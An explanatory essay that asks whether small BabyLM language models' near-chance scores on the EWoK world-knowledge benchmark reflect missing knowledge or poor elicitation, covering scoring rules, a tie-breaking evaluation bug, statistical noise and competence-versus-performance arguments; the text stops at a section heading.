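# Near-chance scores on world-knowledge tests in small language models: missing understanding or missing elicitation?

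## What does an EWoK-style test ask of a language model?

A language model is a computer program that estimates how probable a piece of text is. During training, it repeatedly predicts a hidden or upcoming word in a large body of writing, then adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) to make the right word slightly more probable. Leading models train on orders of magnitude more words than a person hears in a lifetime. A smaller group of researchers trains models on roughly as many words as a child hears, between 10 million and 100 million, to see how much of a language a model can learn from so little text.

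These small models learn much of English grammar, but they score close to 50%, the level of guessing, on Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK), a test of basic physical, social and spatial knowledge. The models may lack the knowledge, they may have it in some form that the test fails to bring out, or the measurement may be too noisy or faulty to tell. The percentage alone can't settle which explanation is right, so we also need to examine which probabilities the test compares and what would make one higher than another.

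### The probability of a text

A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. After "The piano is in front of", a reasonable model would give "the" a high probability, "him" a lower one and "evaporate" almost none. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

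Multiplying many probabilities soon gives a tiny number, so researchers add their logarithms instead. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the text they form has probability 0.01. Its log-probability is the natural logarithm of 0.01, about −4.6, which is also the sum of the three tokens' logarithms. Log-probabilities are never positive, and a value nearer zero means a more probable text. A text whose log-probability is 0.7 higher than another's is about twice as probable. Surprisal is log-probability with the sign flipped. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) compare it with the time people take to read each word.

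Some models learn by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides. These models have no natural left-to-right product of probabilities, so researchers usually hide each token in turn and add up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives the hidden tokens. This sum, called a pseudo log-likelihood, serves the same purpose.

Log-probability scoring tests a model by computing the log-probability of two texts and noting which is higher. When researchers write that a model "prefers" a text, they usually mean that it gave that text the higher log-probability. The model receives no question or instructions and doesn't have to phrase an answer. This matters a good deal for very small models, since many of them cannot follow a written question.

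Comparing two arbitrary texts this way would reveal little, because a long sentence nearly always has a lower log-probability than a short one, and rare words also lower it. The usual remedy is a minimal pair, two texts that differ in one controlled respect, so that a preference can be traced to that difference. "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks" are a minimal pair, and a model that has learned English agreement should give the first a higher probability. BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, tests grammar by measuring how often a model gives the higher probability to the acceptable sentence in such pairs.

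### The BabyLM Challenge

Most of the small models with EWoK scores come from the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train the best language model on a limited number of words. The competition sets its ceiling at 100 million words because children hear fewer than that by the age of 13, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the call for the 2026 edition, keeps the Strict track, which allows at most 100 million words of training text, and the Strict-Small track, which allows at most 10 million. It also adds a Multilingual track covering English, Dutch and Chinese.

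The rules also cap repetition by limiting a Strict model to a billion words of training, counting repeats, and a Strict-Small model to 100 million, usually ten passes through the corpus. The organisers introduced the cap in 2025, after an edition in which more computation correlated with better results. They thought it implausible that a child would hear every sentence hundreds of times, and they wanted groups with modest computers to be able to compete. Entrants may train on text from a larger model if those words count towards the budget, but they may not train their model to copy the larger model's output probabilities.

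Entrants may also assemble their own training text. Many start from the official corpus, for which Gul and colleagues list these sources:

| Source | Kind of text | Words in the 100M corpus |
|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | Speech to children | 28.4 million |
| Project Gutenberg | Children's stories | 25.5 million |
| OpenSubtitles | Film subtitles | 21.8 million |
| Simple English Wikipedia | Encyclopaedia articles in plain English | 15.3 million |
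| British National Corpus | Dialogue | 7.6 million |
| Switchboard | Dialogue | 0.2 million |

Nearly three fifths of these words are therefore speech or scripted dialogue, an unusually large share for a language model's training text. A test made up of tidy written descriptions of who stands where uses a different kind of language.

The models also have few parameters. GPT-BERT, one of the organisers' baselines for entrants to beat, learns to predict both upcoming words and hidden ones. Charpentier and colleagues trained it with about 120 million parameters for Strict and about 31 million for Strict-Small. Every entry must include a function that scores a sequence of words without further training, and much of the evaluation compares two such scores. Even unusual architectures can meet this requirement with some work. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes models with no fixed vocabulary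 of word pieces, and the researchers had to write their own code to turn the models' output into the probabilities each task needs.

EWoK entered the Challenge in 2024 as a hidden task, which the organisers withheld so that nobody could tune a model to it. It has remained in the Challenge since, and in 2026 it was, like BLiMP, one of the official tasks that require no extra training. The organisers also filter out test material containing words that are rare in the training corpus, because a model might fail on such material only because it had too few examples of those words in training.

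### Two contexts and two targets

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2025) designed the test in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* with larger models in mind, before it was used on small ones. They wanted to separate knowledge of a concept from knowledge of which words tend to occur together. A model could complete "The ice cube in the hot pan" with "melted" because it represents something about heat and ice, or because "ice" and "melted" often appear in the same sentence. A test built from familiar sentences would not distinguish between these explanations.

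The EWoK framework sorts concepts, such as left and right or help and deceive, into 11 domains. These are social interactions, properties and relations; physical interactions, dynamics and relations; material properties and dynamics; agent properties; quantitative properties; and spatial relations. For each concept, the researchers wrote templates with open slots for people, objects and places. They filled each of the 880 templates five ways to produce the published dataset of 4,374 items, slightly fewer than the 4,400 that five complete fillings would give.

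The five fillings of a template share a single underlying question, so 4,374 items provide much less independent evidence than 4,374 unrelated questions would. The domains also differ greatly in size. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports 75 items in the smallest domain and 1,130 in the largest, so the largest counts about fifteen times as much as the smallest in a plain average over items.

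An item has two parts, each in two versions. The context sets up a situation in a sentence or two. The target is a sentence that fits the situation or does not. One of the items in the spatial domain reads:

- Context 1 (C1): The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left.
- Context 2 (C2): The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right.
- Target 1 (T1): The piano is right of Ali.
- Target 2 (T2): The piano is left of Ali.

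Someone who faces a piano and turns left ends up with the piano on the right. T1 therefore fits C1, and T2 fits C2, assuming that "right" means Ali's own right and that the turn is roughly a quarter turn. The contexts form a minimal pair, and so do the targets. The reader has to combine the two sentences of the context, since neither alone shows where the piano is, but doesn't need specialist knowledge or rare vocabulary.

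If the test used only C1, the model would just have to give T1 a higher probability than T2. A model might fail because "left" is more common in its training text, where it is also the past tense of "leave". Another could pass because "right" was more common in its text. Neither result would depend on what the model knows about pianos or turning. In the full item, each target is correct once and incorrect once, so a general preference for "left" doesn't help the model pass.

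The wording also prevents a model from passing by the cruder strategy of repeating words from the context. The correct pairings are "turns left" with "right of Ali" and "turns right" with "left of Ali". A model that merely raised the probability of words that had already occurred would assign a higher probability to "left of Ali" after "turns left", and would get the whole item wrong.

### Scoring an item

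EWoK's main score uses the log-probability of the target given the context. If the target consists of the tokens t1 to tn, then

log P(T | C) = log P(t1 | C) + log P(t2 | C, t1) + … + log P(tn | C, t1, …, tn−1).

The sum includes only the target's tokens. Each term depends on the context, but the probability of the context itself is left out, so whether people in the training text turn left more often than right does not directly affect the sum.

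The test then compares each target's probability in the two contexts. For the first target, log P(T1 | C1) must exceed log P(T1 | C2). In the example, the model must find it more probable that the piano is on the right after Ali turns left than after Ali turns right. For the second target, log P(T2 | C2) must exceed log P(T2 | C1). A model gets one point if both inequalities hold, half a point if only one does, and zero if neither does.

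Here are four log-probabilities, invented for illustration:

| | After C1 (turns left) | After C2 (turns right) |
|---|---|---|
| T1 (piano is right of Ali) | −11.2 | −11.9 |
| T2 (piano is left of Ali) | −9.4 | −9.1 |

T1 has a higher value after C1 than after C2, and T2 has a higher value after C2 than after C1, so the item earns a full point. It earns the point even though this imaginary model assigns a far higher probability to "left of Ali" than to "right of Ali" after both contexts. One can write log P(T | C) as g(T) + f(T, C), where g(T) is how probable the target is in general and f(T, C) is how much the context raises or lowers it. Each comparison has the same target on both sides, so g(T) cancels and only the effect of the context remains.

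The size of the effect does not change the score. T1 is about twice as probable after the right context as after the wrong one, and T2 is only about 1.35 times as probable, but a ratio of 1.01 would have earned the same point.

The cancellation works for targets, but contexts have no such protection within a single comparison. Suppose the value for T2 after C1 were −8.8 instead of −9.4. T2 would then be likelier after the wrong context, and the item would earn half a point. One way to arrive at exactly those totals is this, again with invented numbers:

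| Part of the target | After C1 | After C2 |
|---|---|---|
| "The piano is" | −4.0 | −4.5 |
| "right of Ali" | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| "left of Ali" | −4.8 | −4.6 |

This model responds correctly to the decisive words, since "right" becomes slightly likelier after "turns left", and "left" after "turns right". But both targets open with "The piano is", which for some unrelated reason is likelier after C1. That difference of 0.5 outweighs the 0.2 from the decisive words, so both targets score higher after C1 and the model loses half the item. The example doesn't show how often this happens in real models, but it does show that a model can be weakly sensitive to the decisive words and still lose points under the rule. Weak sensitivity is what one might expect after training on 10 million words.

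The BabyLM literature sometimes seems to describe a different comparison. Charpentier and colleagues liken EWoK to tasks in which a model must "assign the highest probability to the correct continuation". Taken literally, that means fixing the context and comparing the two targets. With the first set of invented numbers, the model would then choose "left of Ali" after both contexts and score 50%, whereas it would score 100% under the rule of Ivanova and colleagues. The phrase comes from a passing analogy and doesn't specify what the Challenge's code does, so it is weak evidence that the two scores differ. Still, anyone who compares a BabyLM percentage with one from the EWoK paper should first check that both were calculated the same way.

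### Why 50% is the floor for guessing

A model that favours C1 whatever the target gets T1 right and T2 wrong, so it earns half a point on every item and 50% overall. A model that always favours C2 also scores 50%. This is the main reason for giving partial credit and for calling 50% the chance level. Without the half points, a constant answer would earn zero.

Flipping a coin for each comparison also averages about 50%, with roughly a quarter of the items fully right, half of them half right and a quarter fully wrong. A model that did not use the context would assign each target the same probability in both situations. In practice, a neural network's values almost never tie exactly, so tiny, meaningless differences would decide each comparison, and the result would resemble coin flips.

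A model can therefore score below chance. One that reliably repeated words from the context would score 0% on the piano item, and well below 50% on a dataset full of such items. A model could also average 50% by getting full marks on half the items and none on the other half, even though it would be responding to the context every time. Counting how many items score one point, half a point or zero would separate these cases, which can't be done from the average alone.

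### What people say about the same items

An answer key written by researchers can be wrong, or right only on one reading of a sentence. Ivanova and colleagues therefore recruited 1,262 people to rate the plausibility of the material from 1 to 5. If the key is correct, "The piano is right of Ali" should get a higher rating when Ali has turned left than when Ali has turned right, and "The piano is left of Ali" should show the reverse. Where people's ratings don't follow that pattern, a model's failure to follow it is only weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge being tested.

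The ratings also provide a human baseline for the models, though the comparison is uneven. People received a question in words and answered it deliberately, whereas log-probability scoring gives the model no question and infers its judgement from the probability it assigns to the target. Plausibility and probability are related because writers mostly describe situations that make sense, but many plausible sentences are improbable because hardly anyone has a reason to write them. Keeping the target fixed removes much of this gap between plausibility and probability. Ivanova and colleagues also tried prompting the models with the question in words.

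People did better than all 20 models in that study. The smallest model had 1.3 billion parameters, about eleven times as many as the larger GPT-BERT baseline in the BabyLM Challenge.

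## What have small models scored, and is it better than guessing?

In *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, Ivanova and colleagues report that people scored 95.1% on the full EWoK dataset and the best of the 20 models tested scored 80.1%. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, scored 65.5%. All of these models are old, so these results don't show what a leading model of 2026 would score. Scores also differed widely by domain, with the models doing best on social interactions and worst on spatial relations, the domain of the piano item.

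The BabyLM Challenge drops test items that contain rare words, so *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* cautions that results on these reduced sets are not directly comparable with results on the full ones.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

Teams submitted 64 models in 2024, and most scored close to 50% on EWoK. GPT-BERT won both text-only tracks, Strict (100 million training words) and Strict-Small (10 million). It scored 58.4% on EWoK in Strict, the highest of any entry, and 54.6% in Strict-Small. On BLiMP, the grammar test, it scored 86.1% and 81.2%. The next two models in the overall ranking scored 52.0% and 52.6% on EWoK in Strict, and 54.3% and 51.5% in Strict-Small.

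In 2025 the Challenge drew 32 models. Charpentier and colleagues show the EWoK results only as colours on a chart, on a scale marked from 50% to 54%. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) gives individual scores for the strongest 2025 models and compares its own models with them. The version of GPT-BERT that learned mainly by predicting the next word scored 52.3% when trained on 100 million words and 49.5% when trained on 10 million. AMLM Hard Decay, which won the Strict-Small prize for language tasks, scored 51.0%.

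GPT-BERT scored five or six points lower in 2025 than in 2024, at both sizes. At least three things had changed. The 2024 models were trained for more than the ten passes through the corpus that the 2025 rules allowed, their developers had adjusted the training text, and the organisers had since rewritten the evaluation software from scratch. The scores alone don't show which of these changes mattered.

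On the public leaderboard in September 2026, the highest EWoK score among the 55 Strict entries was 59.54%. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) describes the model that achieved it, which has 304 million parameters and a separate channel for relations between words. The organisers' GPT-2 baseline, with 98 million parameters, scored 54.37%.

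*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten leading entries in the Strict-Small track as of 8 September. Their EWoK scores range from 49.82% to 56.07%, and guessing would score 50%. The lowest belongs to the entry with the highest overall score, which an autonomous AI research system called Qiushi Engine developed. Scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, don't help predict EWoK scores. The correlation across the ten entries is about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

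| Year | Training words | Model | EWoK | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100M | GPT-BERT, track winner | 58.4 | 86.1 |
| 2024 | 100M | LTG-BERT, best baseline | 51.9 | 69.2 |
| 2024 | 10M | GPT-BERT, track winner | 54.6 | 81.2 |
| 2024 | 10M | BabyLlama, best baseline | 50.7 | 69.8 |
| 2025 | 100M | GPT-BERT, next-word version | 52.3 | 79.3 |
| 2025 | 10M | GPT-BERT, next-word version | 49.5 | 71.7 |
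| 2025 | 10M | AMLM Hard Decay, language-task winner | 51.0 | 71.4 |
| 2026 | 100M | Brasoveanu and colleagues' widest model | 59.5 | 79.5 |
| 2026 | 100M | GPT-2 baseline | 54.4 | 74.7 |
| 2026 | 10M | WWM curriculum, highest EWoK of the ten leading entries | 56.1 | 67.2 |
| 2026 | 10M | Qiushi Engine, highest overall score | 49.8 | 68.3 |
| 2026 | 10M | GPT-2 baseline | 50.6 | 65.2 |

Small year-to-year differences in this table mean little. Besides the 2025 changes, the organisers replaced both training corpora with detoxified versions for 2026, according to BabyLM.

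### Scores of 60–70% that came from ties

In 2024, many teams with masked models, which fill in hidden words, first reported EWoK scores of around 60–70%. The organisers traced these scores to the evaluation software. For each comparison, it chose the more probable of two options, but when the probabilities were exactly equal, it chose the option labelled 0.

That rule is harmless if the right answer is equally often option 0 and option 1. It is far from harmless if the right answer is always option 0, because every tie then counts as a success. Suppose a model ties on a share t of the comparisons and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is

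t + (1 − t)/2 = 0.5 + t/2.

If 400 of 1,000 comparisons are ties, a model with no relevant knowledge gets all 400 ties right and about half of the other 600, for a total of about 700, or 70%. It would need only 200 ties to score about 60%. Its reported score could therefore have been higher than GPT-2 XL's.

The organisers changed the rule so that the program chose at random between tied options, and most models' scores fell to between 50% and 60%. They confirmed the corrected scores with a script that didn't use the same software. Their account implies that label 0 was usually the right answer on EWoK, since the old rule would not otherwise have raised the scores.

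Among the tests that need no extra training, only EWoK had this problem. The organisers could closely reproduce the teams' scores on the others, whichever way they broke ties. They don't explain why EWoK had so many ties, but the design of its items suggests a reason. BLiMP compares two different sentences, which almost never get exactly the same probability. (Yang and colleagues found seven BLiMP pairs out of 59,875 in which the sentences were identical by mistake.) EWoK, as its designers score it, compares the same target after two contexts that differ by a word or so, so anything that stops the context from affecting the target's score produces an exact tie on EWoK but doesn't affect BLiMP.

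Rounding could produce these ties. In bfloat16, a compact number format common in machine learning, values between 32 and 64 are 0.25 apart. If a target has a log-probability near −40 and the context shifts it by 0.1, both versions would often round to the same number. Rounding would explain why only some items tied, but not why masked models in particular had the problem. A bug that dropped the context from some items when scoring masked models would explain that better. Both explanations are conjectures. If rounding did cause the ties, they indicate that the context barely changed these models' probabilities.

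### How far luck can move a guesser's score

With the fault corrected, most scores lie between 49% and 55%. Whether 52% is better than guessing depends on how far a guessing model would stray from 50% by luck.

A model that guesses has a 0.5 probability of getting each comparison right. If the n comparisons are independent, the standard error, which measures the typical distance between the score and 50%, is 0.5/√n. With 2,200 comparisons, that is 0.5/46.9, or 1.07 percentage points. About 95% of guessers score within 1.96 standard errors of 50%, which here is between 47.9% and 52.1%.

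BabyLM's reduced EWoK set is larger than that. The organisers list how many test examples remain in each of the 11 domains after filtering, and the total is 7,618, including 2,210 in agent properties. Each example is evidently a single comparison, with two per item, because no domain has more than twice as many examples as it has items in the full dataset. Spatial relations, for instance, has 245 items in the full dataset and 490 examples in the reduced set. The reduced set therefore holds about 3,800 items, or about 87% of the original. The filter removed half of the items in material dynamics and about 1% of those in social relations. The set has probably stayed the same since, because the BLiMP count that Yang and colleagues give for 2026 matches the 2024 count.

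With 7,618 independent comparisons, the 95% range for a guesser narrows to 48.9–51.1%, so even 52% would be clearly better than chance. But two features of the data make this test too lenient.

The range of scores expected from guessing depends partly on how the subtasks are weighted. The organisers call the scores in their 2024 results "macro averages", which normally means that every subtask counts equally, whatever its size. Their figures for another test support this reading. GPT-BERT's 76.8% on the BLiMP Supplement is the plain mean of five subtask scores, although one subtask has 64 questions and another has 3,867. If they averaged EWoK's 11 domains the same way, physical dynamics, with 120 comparisons, would count as much as agent properties, with 2,210. Scores on small domains are noisier, so equal weighting would make the average noisier too and widen the range expected from guessing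 to 48.4–51.6%.

The other matters more. The comparisons are not independent, because the five items built from a template share one underlying question. Statisticians handle this with a correction factor for the variance:

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of comparisons per template, about 8.7 here, and ρ is the correlation between results on the same template. If ρ is 0, the factor is 1 and nothing changes. If ρ is 0.1, the range for a guesser becomes 48.5–51.5%, and with ρ at 0.3 it becomes 48.0–52.0%. If all comparisons from a template succeed or fail together, the 7,618 comparisons carry no more information than 880 coin flips, and the range runs from 46.7% to 53.3%, or 3.3 points either side.

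The true value is somewhere in between. A guesser is unlikely to show full agreement within a template, since a constant preference for one context gets only half of each item right. But several templates test the same pair of concepts, so even 880 may overstate the number of independent questions in places. In 2024, teams had to upload an answer for every test example, so anyone with those files could estimate ρ directly.

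### The best of sixty guessers

Headlines quote the best score of the year, and the best of many guessers will look good by luck. If 60 models all guess, the highest score lies on average 2.32 standard errors above 50%. In one year out of 20 it would lie more than about 3.1 standard errors above. Applying this to the cases above, and to the two complications combined, gives the following:

| What counts as an independent unit | 95% range for one guesser | Expected best of 60 | Best of 60 exceeds this 1 time in 20 |
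|---|---|---|---|
| 2,200 comparisons | 47.9–52.1 | 52.5 | 53.3 |
| 7,618 comparisons | 48.9–51.1 | 51.3 | 51.8 |
| 7,618 comparisons, equal weight per domain | 48.4–51.6 | 51.9 | 52.5 |
| 880 templates | 46.7–53.3 | 53.9 | 55.3 |
| 880 templates, equal weight per domain | 45.5–54.5 | 55.3 | 57.2 |

The template rows assume that every template survived the filter. If some didn't, the ranges in those rows are slightly too narrow. All rows also assume that the models guess independently, but many teams submit several versions of one model, so the effective number of independent models is below 60 and the expected best score is a little lower than shown.

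GPT-BERT's 58.4% and the 2026 model's 59.5% are above even the threshold in the last row, so we can conclude that both models did better than guessing without making favourable assumptions about the templates. There is further evidence for GPT-BERT, which had both the highest average over all the tests and the highest EWoK score of all 64 models. If EWoK scores were luck, the overall winner would also have the top EWoK score only about once in 64 tries, or slightly more often because EWoK is part of the average.

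Models trained on 10 million words are harder to judge. GPT-BERT's 54.6% in 2024 is far above luck if the comparisons are independent, but below the expected best in the last row. Interpreting the 2026 entries also depends on such assumptions. Brasoveanu and colleagues report that their better Strict-Small model placed sixth of 127 on EWoK with 52.93%. The sixth-best of 127 guessers should score about 51.0% if comparisons are independent, which would put the model well above luck, but about 52.9% if templates are the unit, which is almost exactly what the model scored.

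### Repeated runs and larger corpora

Retraining a model is a more telling check. If the model is guessing, a second training run with different random starting values should guess differently, and its score should be as likely to fall below 50% as above. Brasoveanu and colleagues trained a model three times with one of their 100-million-word recipes and got 56.66%, 55.23% and 55.35%, which suggests that it wasn't just guessing. The three runs share their training text and test items, so they may also share a bias that happens to fit the answer key, but the result doesn't come from one fortunate run.

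The same three runs differ by up to 1.43 points with only the random start changed, so a single score per recipe is weak evidence of which recipe is better. Brasoveanu and colleagues measured a gain of 1.77 points from switching to a different optimisation method, slightly more than that spread. Yang and colleagues saw EWoK fall from 53.54% to 51.51% when they removed the training signal from about 48,000 chosen tokens, and to 51.93% when they removed it from a different set of about 48,000. With one run per condition, neither drop is clearly more than noise. Gülbahar and colleagues average their own models' EWoK scores over three runs, and they treat EWoK as supplementary partly because it appears noisier than their main tests.

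Comparing the two track sizes avoids much of the noise. Several groups trained the same kind of model on 10 million and on 100 million words and scored both on the same items. If both were guessing, the model trained on more words would score higher half the time.

| Model | 10M words | 100M words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, 2024 | 54.6 | 58.4 | *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* |
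| GPT-BERT, next-word version, 2025 | 49.5 | 52.3 | Gülbahar and colleagues |
| RecursiveGPT | 52.0 | 54.7 | Gülbahar and colleagues |
| GPT-2 baseline, 2026 | 50.6 | 54.4 | *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* |
| SubSegGPT | 49.8 | 51.7 | *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* |
| DeBERTa | 50.3 | 52.4 | *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* |
| SubSegDeBERTa | 51.0 | 55.4 | *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* |
| Dual-attention model, 12 layers | 50.2 | 56.7 | Brasoveanu and colleagues |

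In all eight pairs, the model trained on 100 million words scores higher than the one trained on 10 million, by about 3.5 points on average. If the pairs were independent, this would happen by luck once in 256 times. They aren't fully independent, since they use the same items and mostly the same corpora. In at least two pairs, the 100-million-word model also has about four times as many parameters. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if the 100-million-word models merely guess. Most of them seem to score a few points above chance, though the margin is too small for any single score to establish. At 10 million words, six of the eight models score within about a point of 50%.

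### Failing to beat chance and being at chance

Qiushi Engine's 49.82% lies inside every range in the table of guessers, so we can't tell the model from a guesser by this score. How strongly that suggests the model is guessing depends on whether the test would have detected a small ability.

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference from guessing. Suppose a model's true accuracy, its average over an unlimited supply of such items, is 52%. With 7,618 independent comparisons, its score would fall outside the range expected from guessing 94% of the time. If templates are the independent unit, that happens only 22% of the time, so nearly four in five such models would look like guessers. A model would then need a true accuracy of about 54.7% to have an 80% chance of detection, which is higher than almost all the 10-million-word models have scored.

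The formula for ties converts these accuracies into the share of answers a model knows. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the comparisons and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is 0.5 + k/2. A true accuracy of 52% then corresponds to knowing 4% of the answers, 54.7% to about 9%, GPT-BERT's 58.4% to about 17%, and the human score of 95.1% to about 90%. A model that scores near chance may therefore still know one answer in 20. The formula is a simplification, because a model can also be systematically wrong on some items, which cancels out what it knows elsewhere.

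To show that a model is at chance, one must first choose a difference from 50% that is too small to matter, say 2 points either way. The model then counts as at chance for practical purposes if its score's 90% interval lies entirely between 48% and 52%, a rule that keeps the risk of wrongly calling it at chance to 5%. Qiushi Engine's model meets this standard if the comparisons are treated as independent, because its interval is then 48.9–50.8%. Treating templates as the independent units widens the interval to 47.0–52.6%, which is too wide to pass. Even a score of exactly 50% would then fail, because the interval would extend 2.8 points either way. EWoK would need about 1,700 independent templates, nearly twice the 880 it has, for a score of exactly 50% to pass.

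The organisers wrote after the 2024 edition that "current systems do not learn world knowledge within 100M words". The scores of the best 100-million-word models contradict this, at least if beating chance on EWoK counts as some world knowledge. The claim may be true of the 10-million-word models, but a score near 50% on these items is too imprecise to establish it.

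## What would count as missing understanding, and what as missing elicitation?

Even if we knew that a small model's true accuracy on EWoK was 50%, we wouldn't know why. To find out, we would have to change the test or the model and see whether the accuracy is different.

### Four explanations and their predictions

The most direct explanation for a near-chance score is that the model never learned the material. Nothing in its parameters would then distinguish, for example, the results of a left turn from those of a right turn.

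A model might instead have uncombined knowledge, meaning that it has learned facts about words but can't combine them with a new context. It could raise the probability of "melted" after "ice", and treat "left" and "right" as opposites, yet be unable to work out where Ali's piano is after a turn.

With masked knowledge, the model can work out where the piano is, but something else about the test, such as an unfamiliar style of sentence, lowers its score. Better elicitation would then raise the score.

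Finally, the measurement may be faulty or too coarse. In that case, the model's probabilities shift in the right direction, but a scoring error, a bad answer key or too few independent items hide the shift.

The table sets out what each explanation predicts. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of a particular task.

| Explanation | Researchers make the test easier | They add training text | They fine-tune the model |
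|---|---|---|---|
| Absent knowledge | The score stays near 50% | It rises only if the new text contains the missing knowledge | It rises only on concepts in the examples |
| Uncombined knowledge | It rises only on items that a word association can solve | More facts of the same kind help little; text about changing situations may help | A few examples do little; after many, the gain may spread to other concepts |
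| Masked knowledge | It rises once the obstacle is gone, even if the item needs the same knowledge | It can rise even if the text lacks the tested knowledge | It rises after a few examples, including on other concepts |
| Faulty measurement | It changes when researchers correct the scoring or add items | A real gain may be too small to show | A large jump on the same items would count against this explanation |

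A test item can be made easier by reducing either its difficulty or its demands, which Hu and Frank (2024) distinguish in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, whereas word problems add a demand unrelated to arithmetic. Telling the model outright which side of Ali the piano is on would make the EWoK item less difficult. Rewriting the same turn in the style of speech to a child would change only the demands, so a gain from that would be much better evidence of masked knowledge.

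Some of the predictions overlap. Uncombined and masked knowledge both allow fine-tuning gains that spread to new concepts. They differ mainly in how many examples this takes, and there is no obvious threshold. Adding training text without controlling its content does little to distinguish the explanations. All eight pairs of models improved from 10 million to 100 million words, which fits absent, uncombined and masked knowledge about equally well. Different explanations may also hold for different items.

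### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish a system's competence, which is what it knows, from its performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, credits the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas someone who speaks only English and fails to follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

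Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction without assuming that a machine knows anything. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely its behaviour meets that standard in the experiment. They complain that language model researchers readily suspect that a model with a good score lacks competence, but seldom consider that a model with a poor score may have it.

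Task demands can make performance differ from competence. Hu and Frank describe a task demand as a feature of a task that creates challenges unrelated to the ability being tested, and they acknowledge that this definition is informal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand the question's wording.

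### Infants who look and toddlers who search

In developmental psychology, two kinds of experiment once seemed to show that infants know more about solid objects than two-year-olds do.

In a 1992 study, psychologists showed three-month-olds a ball that rolled from the left and disappeared behind a screen. When the screen went up, the ball was resting against a wall at the right. After several repetitions, the experimenters put an obstacle on the track in front of the wall, with its top showing above the screen, and rolled the ball again. This time the screen went up to show the ball either stopped at the obstacle or resting against the wall, as if it had passed through the obstacle. The infants looked longer at the impossible outcome. A control group, which saw the ball in the same two places but without any impossible movement, looked equally long at both.

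In a study from 2000, toddlers watched a ball roll down a similar ramp, but they had to find it themselves. A screen with four doors hid the track, and a barrier that stuck up above the screen stopped the ball behind one of the doors. None of the 16 two-year-olds did better than guessing, compared with three of the 16 children aged two and a half and 13 of the 16 three-year-olds. Some two-year-olds opened the same door every time, much as a model can score 50% on EWoK by always favouring the same context.

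Follow-up experiments narrowed down the cause. With a transparent screen between the doors, 6 of 20 two-year-olds beat chance. In another version, the children watched the ball come to rest before the screen came down, so they no longer had to reason about solid objects, but only 2 of 18 beat chance. When a puppet opened the doors and the toddlers only watched, they looked longer when the ball turned up on the wrong side of the barrier, as the infants had.

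Two-year-olds kept failing even when the ball was stationary and they no longer needed the knowledge in question, so a lack of that knowledge can't fully explain the failure. In an EWoK counterpart, the context would state the answer in different words, and a model that still failed would have a problem that isn't specific to turning or to pianos.

But this precedent supports masked knowledge in small models less than it might seem to. Log-probability scoring already resembles the looking task, because it measures how unexpected an outcome is and requires no plan or action. Small models therefore do badly on the counterpart of the test that infants pass. Infants' longer looking may also show only that they recognise an impossible outcome once they see it, not that they can predict where the ball will be. The researchers had still not settled which part of the search task made the toddlers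 fail.

### The case that the knowledge is missing

*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* claims that current systems don't learn world knowledge from 100 million words. The best scores contradict this as a general claim, but there is a good argument that it holds for the models near 50%. Models that score near chance on EWoK do much better on BLiMP, which also relies on probabilities alone, so an elicitation problem would have to hide their world knowledge without hiding their grammar. The challenge's organisers had also removed items containing rare words, which eliminates one of the more obvious obstacles. They suggest that the corpus may lack the knowledge or that current architectures learn grammar more readily, and either explanation would mean that the models don't have the knowledge.

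Failure can become good evidence that an ability is absent once researchers have dealt with the superficial explanations. Firestone describes a project to teach a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language, in case only the vocal tract was keeping chimpanzees from speaking. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax. For machines, Firestone cites nine image-recognition networks that other researchers trained to judge whether two shapes were the same. All nine stayed at or near chance. On one of these problems, people need six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

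Firestone accepts that some other test might still reveal the ability, but argues that few superficial explanations are left. A near-chance EWoK score is weaker evidence that an ability is missing, because the image networks had a million opportunities to learn their task, whereas a BabyLM model gets no practice at EWoK before the organisers score it.

The organisers haven't always treated chance scores as a sign of missing ability. Before the 2024 competition, they tried GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, without any training on the tasks or with only a few examples in the prompt. Their baselines often scored at chance, so they switched to fine-tuning, and GPT-BERT averaged 81.5% in the Strict track. This doesn't prove that the models had the ability all along, because fine-tuning may have taught them part of what GLUE measures. But it does show that the same benchmark can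 produce chance scores with one method and good scores with another. The organisers based their conclusion about world knowledge on EWoK scores obtained without fine-tuning.

### The case that the test hides it

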